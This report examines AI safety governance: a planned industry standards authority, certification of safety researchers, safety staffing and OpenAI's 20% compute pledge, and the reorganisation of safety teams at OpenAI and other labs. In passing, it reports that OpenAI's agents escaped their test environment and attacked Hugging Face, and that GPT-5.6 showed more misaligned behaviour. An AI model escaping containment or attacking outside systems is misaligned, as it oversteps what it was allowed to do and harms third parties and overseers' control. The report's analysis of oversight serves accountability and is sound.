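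From 2013, software engineers in the United States could take an examination to become licensed professional engineers, like bridge designers. Only 81 people had taken it when the organisers announced they would withdraw it. Most employers did not ask for the licence and most software work did not legally require it, so engineers gained little by passing. An examination in AI safety would probably fail in the same way unless a law or a large group of employers gave people a reason to take it.

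### The planned standards body

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an organisation provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

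Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body under federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

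The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific requirements. It would also set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and laboratories. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the authority would focus on practical testing and audits rather than broad ethical principles. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does in part.

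Their model was FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers in the United States, but the plan leaves out much of FINRA's system. FINRA requires individual brokers to register and pass examinations, and it can fine them or bar them from working at any member firm. The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. No government would supervise the AI authority, and Stan notes that nobody had set out how it would enforce anything.

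Under the plan, an outside auditor might need a qualification, but a researcher on Anthropic's or OpenAI's own staff would not, so she would have no professional standing of her own to lose or defend. The plan could still help her indirectly. If the authority required a particular test before release, she could point to the rule when a manager wanted to skip the test, and her replacement would face the same rule.

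Practitioners might have some influence over the rules. 李 names Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. The people considered for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and former White House adviser. The organisers had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. An authority with researchers as advisers and other people in charge would resemble the companies. Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which would be a problem in a body meant to judge OpenAI.

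Other companies have their own objections. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to their models once those became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders would write rules that their competitors find hard to meet. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with similar aims, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and thought companies sometimes create such groups mainly to answer public concern.

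Legislators have gone further than the companies in creating a demand for people who can show that they are competent to examine an AI system. California's new register of auditors is close to a licence for evaluators. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require third-party evaluation of models and set up a regulator to enforce its rules. Neither measure addresses the competence of a company's own safety team.

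### Whether the science is too young to certify

One objection to professional standards for AI safety researchers is that nobody knows enough about AI safety to say who is competent. Formal standards usually come late in a field's development. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares five companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards, and notes that such standards record practices developed over decades. The companies have been publishing safety frameworks only since 2023.

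Introducing an examination early could do damage. One written in 2016 might have tested candidates on off-switches and miniature grid worlds. A 2022 version would have covered learning from human preferences at length, while the field was still working out that method's weaknesses. Researchers would have spent months learning the approved answers, and the physicists and mathematicians Anthropic now hires might have been put off. Certification could also give the public more confidence than the science justifies, much as critics say safety teams do.

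In 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers because it considered licensing premature. Software has since become part of aircraft, hospitals and banks, but most people who write it still don't need a licence. An occupation whose methods change every few years can always argue that it is too early for licensing, and its employers will rarely disagree.

The objection is also much stronger against certifying knowledge than against regulating conduct. Britain's General Medical Council could strike doctors off its register for disgraceful behaviour from 1858, decades before medicine had antibiotics. It could judge that a doctor should not lie to patients without knowing how to cure pneumonia. Even with alignment unsolved, a code for safety researchers could likewise require them to report every test they ran, including the unfavourable ones, disclose their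 shares in the company, and record any disagreement with a release decision.

Testing falls between the two. A certificate could reasonably show that an evaluator knows how to keep test questions out of the training data, or how to check whether a model has recognised that it is in a test. It should not imply that she can guarantee the model's behaviour after release. Similarly, financial auditors certify that a company's accounts follow the rules and give a fair picture, but they don't promise that the company will survive.

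## Staff numbers, computing power and published research

Staff and compute are expensive, so a company's spending on them is better evidence of its priorities than its praise for safety research. However, frontier labs do not regularly publish how many people they employ on safety or how much compute those people use. Most of the available figures come from outsiders, former employees and one-off announcements.

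### Counting the people

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked in technical AI safety research and 100 in other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimates were about 600 and 500. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

For the 2025 count, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. His technical list had 68 active organisations and 620 people, compared with the 484 people he had predicted from a growth curve he drew in 2022. The field may have grown faster than he expected, or his search may have been more thorough. The list is rough in places. For example, Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

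| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 estimate | Governance staff, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | Not listed |
| xAI | Not listed | Not listed |

On these figures, the companies employed only about 15% of the world's technical safety researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any one of the companies. The estimates for the companies are probably too low, because their websites rarely show which engineers work on safety.

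Critics objected to McAleese's choice of organisations. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence asked why the governance list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. McAleese agreed to add more companies, but of those three, only OpenAI appears in the revised list. The researcher also thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed at his own centre worked on governing the most advanced AI. Another critic objected that McAleese had counted only people at self-described safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and probably much Chinese research, and expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting.

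### One company's safety share

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing for a sale of shares. This figure covers the whole company, but it is a firmer basis than most for calculating the share of staff who work on safety. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside much larger companies, so total staff numbers there are a poor guide to the size of the AI laboratory.

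McAleese's estimate of 40 technical safety researchers provides a narrow numerator. A broader one adds the former fellows who now do safety work at Anthropic, about 70 people based on the company's own figures.

| Definition | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: an outsider's count of technical researchers | 40 | 5,300 | 0.8% |
| Broader: those 40 plus former fellows in safety jobs | 110 | 5,300 | 2.1% |

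Neither share is exact. The estimate of 40 is a year older than the staff total and may already include some former fellows. Even the broader figure leaves out most of the engineers who build safeguards against misuse, the security staff and the policy team. The share would rise by one percentage point for every 53 more employees Anthropic chose to count.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Former employees can sometimes count safety staff more accurately than outsiders can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 of its staff had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

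OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk, and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers in that reply, and McAleese's estimate of 15 technical researchers a year later is close to Kokotajlo's 16.

Thirty people would have been about 4% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with future systems, and others at the company worked on the safety of ChatGPT and similar products. Some who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could continue similar research. His estimate is good evidence that one group shrank quickly, but it does not show how many people worked on safety at OpenAI overall.

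### The 20% compute pledge

Staff costs are small compared with the cost of compute. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that the company's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion, about 250 times as much. A safety team without enough compute cannot run large experiments, however many researchers it has.

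OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment. This team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the promise in two ways. The opening paragraph introduces the team, then pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage dedicates the same 20%, "over the next four years", to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and adds that OpenAI expects many teams to contribute.

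OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute did not make clear who would receive it, when they would get it, or how OpenAI would measure it. The promise covered only compute the company had already secured, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. A source from the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had explained the schedule. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the rest at the end.

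These readings differ greatly. The table shows the promised compute as a share of all the compute OpenAI would have had if it had 100 units a year in July 2023 and its total then doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

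Even on the most generous reading of the promise, safety would have had a fifth of OpenAI's compute only in the first year. Many people understood the promise to be simpler and larger. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) described it as 20% of the company's computing resources for the team. When OpenAI announced the team, Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

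### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received an ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, between those reviews, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

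A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike also complained publicly about compute, and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, later testified to a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

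Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In either case, the team's resources depended on managers' goodwill, as critics of the companies would expect. But none of the sources said OpenAI withheld compute because the team had found something unwelcome.

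OpenAI could argue that the pledge let it leave most of the compute until the fourth year, which ended in July 2027, so 1–2% in the first year did not break the promise. That reading makes the pledge almost useless to the team it was meant to help. A team whose budget changes every quarter cannot plan experiments around compute that may not arrive for four years, and without a schedule it could not show that any particular refusal was a breach. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a quarter of the way through the pledge's term.

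### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honour the pledge. They asked the company to describe its steps if the answer was yes, and to state what percentage of its compute went to safety if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered yes, so OpenAI did not have to give a percentage.

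Kwon wrote that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% of computing power for safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He maintained that the company had always intended this computing power for safety work across OpenAI rather than for one team. In a post on 1 August, which NDTV reproduced, Altman also promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

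Kwon was partly right, because OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute when it made the original announcement. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. By 2024 the promise had expanded to cover safety in general, so the company could count work such as a ChatGPT filter towards it. Altman's version also dropped the words "secured to date", so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's current compute.

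### What companies report now

No frontier lab appears to regularly publish how much compute it uses for safety. OpenAI has published some related numbers since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, it said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to that work's compute cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

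Monitoring is a real expense, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for it. However, monitoring is closer to detecting problems than to studying their causes. If OpenAI monitored all its work at the same rate, with 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total. The company could then meet most of a 20% promise for "safety efforts" without running any alignment experiments.

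OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives another partial figure. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs OpenAI gave to reinforcement-learning (trial-and-error) experiments on its Astra-class models went to testing new safety and security measures. The figure covers only one kind of work over 18 days, just after a serious incident, and OpenAI did not state the total.

According to the same report, after OpenAI restricted work on Astra for safety reasons on 7 August, GPU use for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Use for other models rose enough to replace about 85% of the loss. Restricting a dangerous model can therefore leave the total amount of research almost unchanged, and safety teams get more compute only if managers decide to give it to them.

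Anthropic could have used its filing to explain to investors what safety costs the company. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thought the filing instead played down Anthropic's willingness to "pay real costs for safety" to make it sound more like a normal business. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety.

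### Papers as a measure

Published papers are easier to count than staff or GPUs. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found about 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of less than one per company per month. Ilan Strauss and colleagues used a wider definition of safety research, including reliability and bias, and also covered Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight. In their data, the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise once people are using a model.

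Counts of published papers show which subjects a company is willing to discuss, but they are a poor guide to how much research it does. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published a well-known paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The paper would count as a success in a tally, although one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas.

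The larger difficulty is that companies decide what to release. They sometimes have good reason to keep a result private, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But they may also hold back findings that are merely embarrassing. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. Outsiders can't tell whether a team that publishes nothing is keeping its work secret or has found nothing. A company that publishes a frank paper about its own model's deception may even look worse than one that never tested for it.

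External evaluators face the same problem. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### When AI agents do the research

Counting researchers made sense when people did nearly all the research. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

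In October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour days each day, up from 3.1 on a similar measure in mid-August. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 230 working days this comes to $552,000, almost exactly the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Two safety teams with the same number of people could therefore have very different resources, depending on how many agents their managers let them run.

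OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, which suggests how researchers value agents relative to colleagues. They were less impressed by the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Hours of agent activity do not measure the quality of the work.

Agents may also help some kinds of research more than others. When OpenAI measured its agents' success in September, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Routine safety testing looks more like checking on training runs. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its figures are least informative about work such as judging whether a model is hiding its intentions.

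If agents help safety researchers less than they help other staff, headcount will not show the difference. Suppose a laboratory has 10 safety researchers and 90 other staff, and agents triple the output of the 90 but raise that of the 10 by only half. Safety researchers would still be 10% of the staff, but their share of the work would fall to about 5%. Their share could also rise, since OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could do alignment research. However, the company warned in the same report that it could not assume progress in safety would keep pace.

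Superalignment's original plan relied on this kind of automation. The team hoped to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then expand its work with "vast amounts of compute". That helps explain why OpenAI's 2023 promise was about compute rather than jobs. As agents take over more of the research, the share of compute given to safety becomes a better measure of commitment than the number of safety staff.

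OpenAI already collects most of the data such a measure would need. It tracks experiments, agent use and GPU allocation closely enough to report a weekly change to one decimal place. But its published averages cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If OpenAI clearly defined who counts as a safety researcher and published separate figures for them, readers could see whether safety researchers get as much help from the agents as the people making the models more capable.

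## What the reorganisations of safety teams show

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI disbanded three teams that journalists have counted among its safety groups. In July 2026 it merged its safety and research staff, and a month later it denied a newspaper's report that it had broken up a fourth team. Each time, the company said the work would continue elsewhere. A company might close its safety teams because it had lost interest in safety or because the teams no longer fitted the work, and it would probably use the same words to announce either decision. Looking at what happened afterwards to the people and their duties is more useful.

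### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff well before the best-known resignations. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company stopped looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Two smaller groups followed in 2024.

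| Team | Dates | Purpose | Size | Leaders | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Learn to control AI much smarter than people | About 20 at the start | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Various research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Not published | Miles Brundage | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
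| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote and explain OpenAI's mission | 7 | Joshua Achiam | Other teams, in similar work |
| Safety Systems | From 2023; merged into research in July 2026 | Make released models safe | Not published | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain (interim) | Continues under the vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; end disputed | Test models for catastrophic risks | Not published | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by type of risk |

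Sutskever and Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced their departures within a day of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told CNN (2024) that it had begun to dissolve the team some weeks before the announcements. It was moving the members into its research groups, which it thought would serve the team's aims better.

Leike explained in a series of posts on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until he "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes without enough compute, despite the pledge of 20%, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do".

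None of these complaints was about the organisation chart. Leike had a separate team, a famous co-leader and a public promise of resources, yet OpenAI could still leave him short of them. His resignation shows how little it achieves to separate a safety team from research when the same executives control the budget, though people who favour separation sometimes cite it too. Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup* records that he soon joined Anthropic to head a new team, so his departure was a greater loss to OpenAI than to the field.

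The end of AGI Readiness was more orderly. Brundage announced it in October 2024 along with his own resignation, in a message to colleagues that the newsletter Obsolete reprinted in full. The team's economists had recently moved out and would work under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage was arranging with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff would join other teams. He also wrote publicly that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, OpenAI closed its readiness team while its leaders accepted that the company was not ready for AGI.

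Mission Alignment may not belong on the list. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* reports that a spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained OpenAI's purpose to employees and the public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team had seven employees when it closed. Achiam had worked on safety for years, and his team may have inherited safety projects from Brundage. Still, we can learn little about alignment research from the closure of a seven-person group that mostly explained the mission.

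The merger of July 2026 involved many more people. Mia Glaese, who had led alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and all the safety teams now reported to her. Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. So did Achiam, by then the company's "chief futurist", after nine years of safety research. In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and acknowledged, as Zeff noted, that it showed more worrying forms of misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Mark Chen's stated reason for the merger was that safety work was getting harder, but that also made it a bad time to lose two experienced people.

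### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. The team was to measure whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and whether they could help with hacking, tailored persuasion, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was also to write the rules that became OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

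Mądry held the post for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another research job, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Candela succeeded him and left the post after about eight months. He revealed this himself on LinkedIn in April 2025, three weeks after leaving it, writing that he had become an "intern" on a team building health care applications.

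OpenAI advertised for a new head that December, and Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). In February 2026 he announced that Scandinaro would take it. Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026). By the end of July he no longer had the job. Preparedness had had three heads in 33 months, and apparently no head for about ten of them.

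The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson denied this to The Next Web on 18 August, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for biological and cyber risks. Neither disputes that Scandinaro stopped running Preparedness and stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

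Whether a distinct Preparedness team still exists remains in dispute. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget accepts OpenAI's version, apologises for its original story and describes the change of leader as the only change. But OpenAI said in its statement that the risk leaders report to Jain, without saying who now heads Preparedness or how many people it has.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, some measuring capabilities and others building safeguards. If that was accurate, the single team described in 2023 had stopped existing more than a year before the Financial Times reported its end. Scandinaro's appointment gave the work one recognisable head again, and OpenAI then divided the work again, this time by type of danger.

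### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has reorganised too, but its severe-risk researchers have had steadier leadership. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. In early 2024 it gathered its safety researchers into one organisation under Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. Rohin Shah and other leaders of the group working on existential risk wrote in August 2024 that the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which together nearly doubled its size.

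Over the same period, Google split up a different group, which had reviewed new projects against the company's ethical principles, and moved most of its members into trust and safety. This drew much less attention than the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Google's record looks closer to OpenAI's if the group's closure counts as a safety closure, but the boundary between safety and ethics is unsettled.

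Anthropic is the hardest case to compare, because its founders include safety researchers and much of the company describes its purpose as safety. There is no well-known case of it closing a team like Superalignment. Since 2023 it has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for its safety framework. The first was co-founder Sam McCandlish, and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024. Outsiders therefore knew whom to hold responsible, but Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer and had an interest in making its models more capable.

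Anthropic has still lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned in February 2026. His resignation letter mentioned AI and bioweapons among several connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he described no specific decision that he opposed. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

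His letter is sincere testimony about pressure inside a company that presents itself as careful, but it is weak evidence of a specific failure. The departures of September 2026 are more informative, because Joe Benton gave an argument that others could check and then took a job where he could act on it. In February, Scandinaro had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, when many people assumed that worried researchers only moved to Anthropic.

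Meta closed two relevant teams before OpenAI closed any. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI. Meta said this would bring them closer to product development. OpenAI said much the same of Superalignment six months later. Both Meta teams dealt mainly with fairness and product harms, so their closure is little evidence about Meta's work on catastrophic risks. Meta had few people working on those risks anyway, by Stephen McAleese's count.

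xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had little safety organisation to reorganise. Three people with safety or model-behaviour roles, including the head of product safety, left around the end of 2025. In the following weeks, users of its chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Former employees told reporters that safety hardly existed as an organisation there. Musk told critics that safety was everyone's job, an approach that integrates safety into other work without employing specialists.

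The comparison with xAI shows why the number of safety teams a company closes is a poor measure of the company, since one that never created a safety team has no closures to count. OpenAI announced Superalignment with two prominent leaders, a four-year deadline and a promise of compute, so many people noticed when it ended. If a competitor had kept 15 people on the same problem without announcing it, and then reassigned them, outsiders might never have known.

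### Weak commitment or ordinary adaptation

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later. A company growing that fast reorganises often, and its safety teams would change even if its leaders valued them highly. Data Phoenix reported that a spokesperson described the end of the Mission Alignment team as routine for a fast-moving company. The alternative explanation is that executives put products ahead of safety whenever the two competed. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after a reorganisation.

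| | If commitment is weak | If the company is adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Staff retention | Safety specialists leave faster than their colleagues, often for similar work elsewhere | Most stay and continue the same work |
| Named ownership | Posts stay empty and changes go unannounced | Each risk quickly gets a named owner |
| Reporting lines | Safety leaders answer to people who must ship products, with no other route upwards | Leaders join decisions earlier and can still take an objection higher |
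| Quality of testing | Tests get shorter, and safety reports come late or not at all | Staff find faults earlier, and fewer appear after release |

The 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety teams are hard to explain as normal turnover. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, 14 of about 30 AGI safety staff left in roughly eight months. Across the company, 67% of recruits were still there after two years, and at that rate about 4 of the 30 would have left. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo was a critic who had just resigned and the company-wide figure covers different years. Even if the true number of departures was half his count, the rate was still well above normal.

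A second count is consistent with his. In October 2024, Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors then at OpenAI, five remained, compared with the roughly 11 who would have remained at the company-wide rate. But the 29 include people who left to found Anthropic, so the count partly reflects an earlier dispute.

The evidence about 2026 is less one-sided. Heidecke and Achiam left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. But OpenAI's chief operating officer, chief revenue officer and Altman's deputy also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a source who said people saw the wider wave as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. So many executives left that the departures of several safety leaders may not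 reflect anything specific to safety. A count of how many ordinary members of the safety teams left after the merger would be a much better test, but nobody has published one.

OpenAI's record on naming who is responsible for safety supports the charge of weak commitment. The company announced neither Mądry's removal nor Candela's. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, did not list the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that had just taken over governing these risks. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that Agarwal led the group and that the leadership would rotate every year. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to learn which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible.

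OpenAI eventually advertised the Preparedness job at a very high salary, which suggests it was not indifferent to the role. But it then let the new head's tenure end after about half a year. Banks have a comparable post, the chief risk officer, with more protection around dismissal. International guidelines for bank supervisors hold that only the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's dismissal, and that the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still have replaced Mądry, but it would have had to tell people outside the company.

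OpenAI has moved its safety reporting lines towards research. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of reporting by The Information, safety began reporting to Chen in the spring of 2026. After July, the head of safety systems reported to Glaese. If both accounts are accurate, the merger added a manager between the head of safety systems and the top of the company. Glaese came from alignment research, so she may understand objections better than most executives. She also has to keep research moving, and OpenAI has not explained how Jain could take a disagreement to someone above Glaese.

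Testing is the most important of the four criteria and the hardest to judge from outside. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called such descriptions unfair and said its practices were still rigorous. That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. It had earlier released Deep Research, a web-searching tool it did class as a frontier model, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new framework but noticed that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been given further training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

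The merger cannot have caused any of this, because it all happened more than a year earlier. It also cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment before the merger took effect. The old structure, with its separate safety teams and a named head of Preparedness, failed to stop them. Supporters of the merger can fairly say that it replaced a structure that did not work. They have had only a few months to show that the new one works better, and OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to check, such as how long each test ran or how many faults staff found during training.

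Weak commitment is therefore the better explanation for 2024, when a well-resourced company promised a team compute, withheld most of it, closed the team within a year and lost about half of the relevant staff. Ordinary adaptation explains Mission Alignment well enough and may turn out to explain the merger. Both explanations can also apply at once. If a company reorganises everything every few months and doesn't specially protect its safety posts, those posts will sometimes sit empty for most of a year even if no executive has decided that safety doesn't matter, and the effect on people who depend on them is much the same.

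### Who resigns in public

Much of what outsiders know about morale in safety teams comes from people who resigned and publicly explained why. They are not a representative sample. People who are satisfied with their jobs don't write open letters about them, and neither do most people who leave for more money or because they are tired. Those who do write tend to be more alarmed than their colleagues, senior enough to interest a newspaper, and rich enough to go without a salary for a while. Reporters also follow OpenAI especially closely, so a resignation there is more likely to become news than one at Meta.

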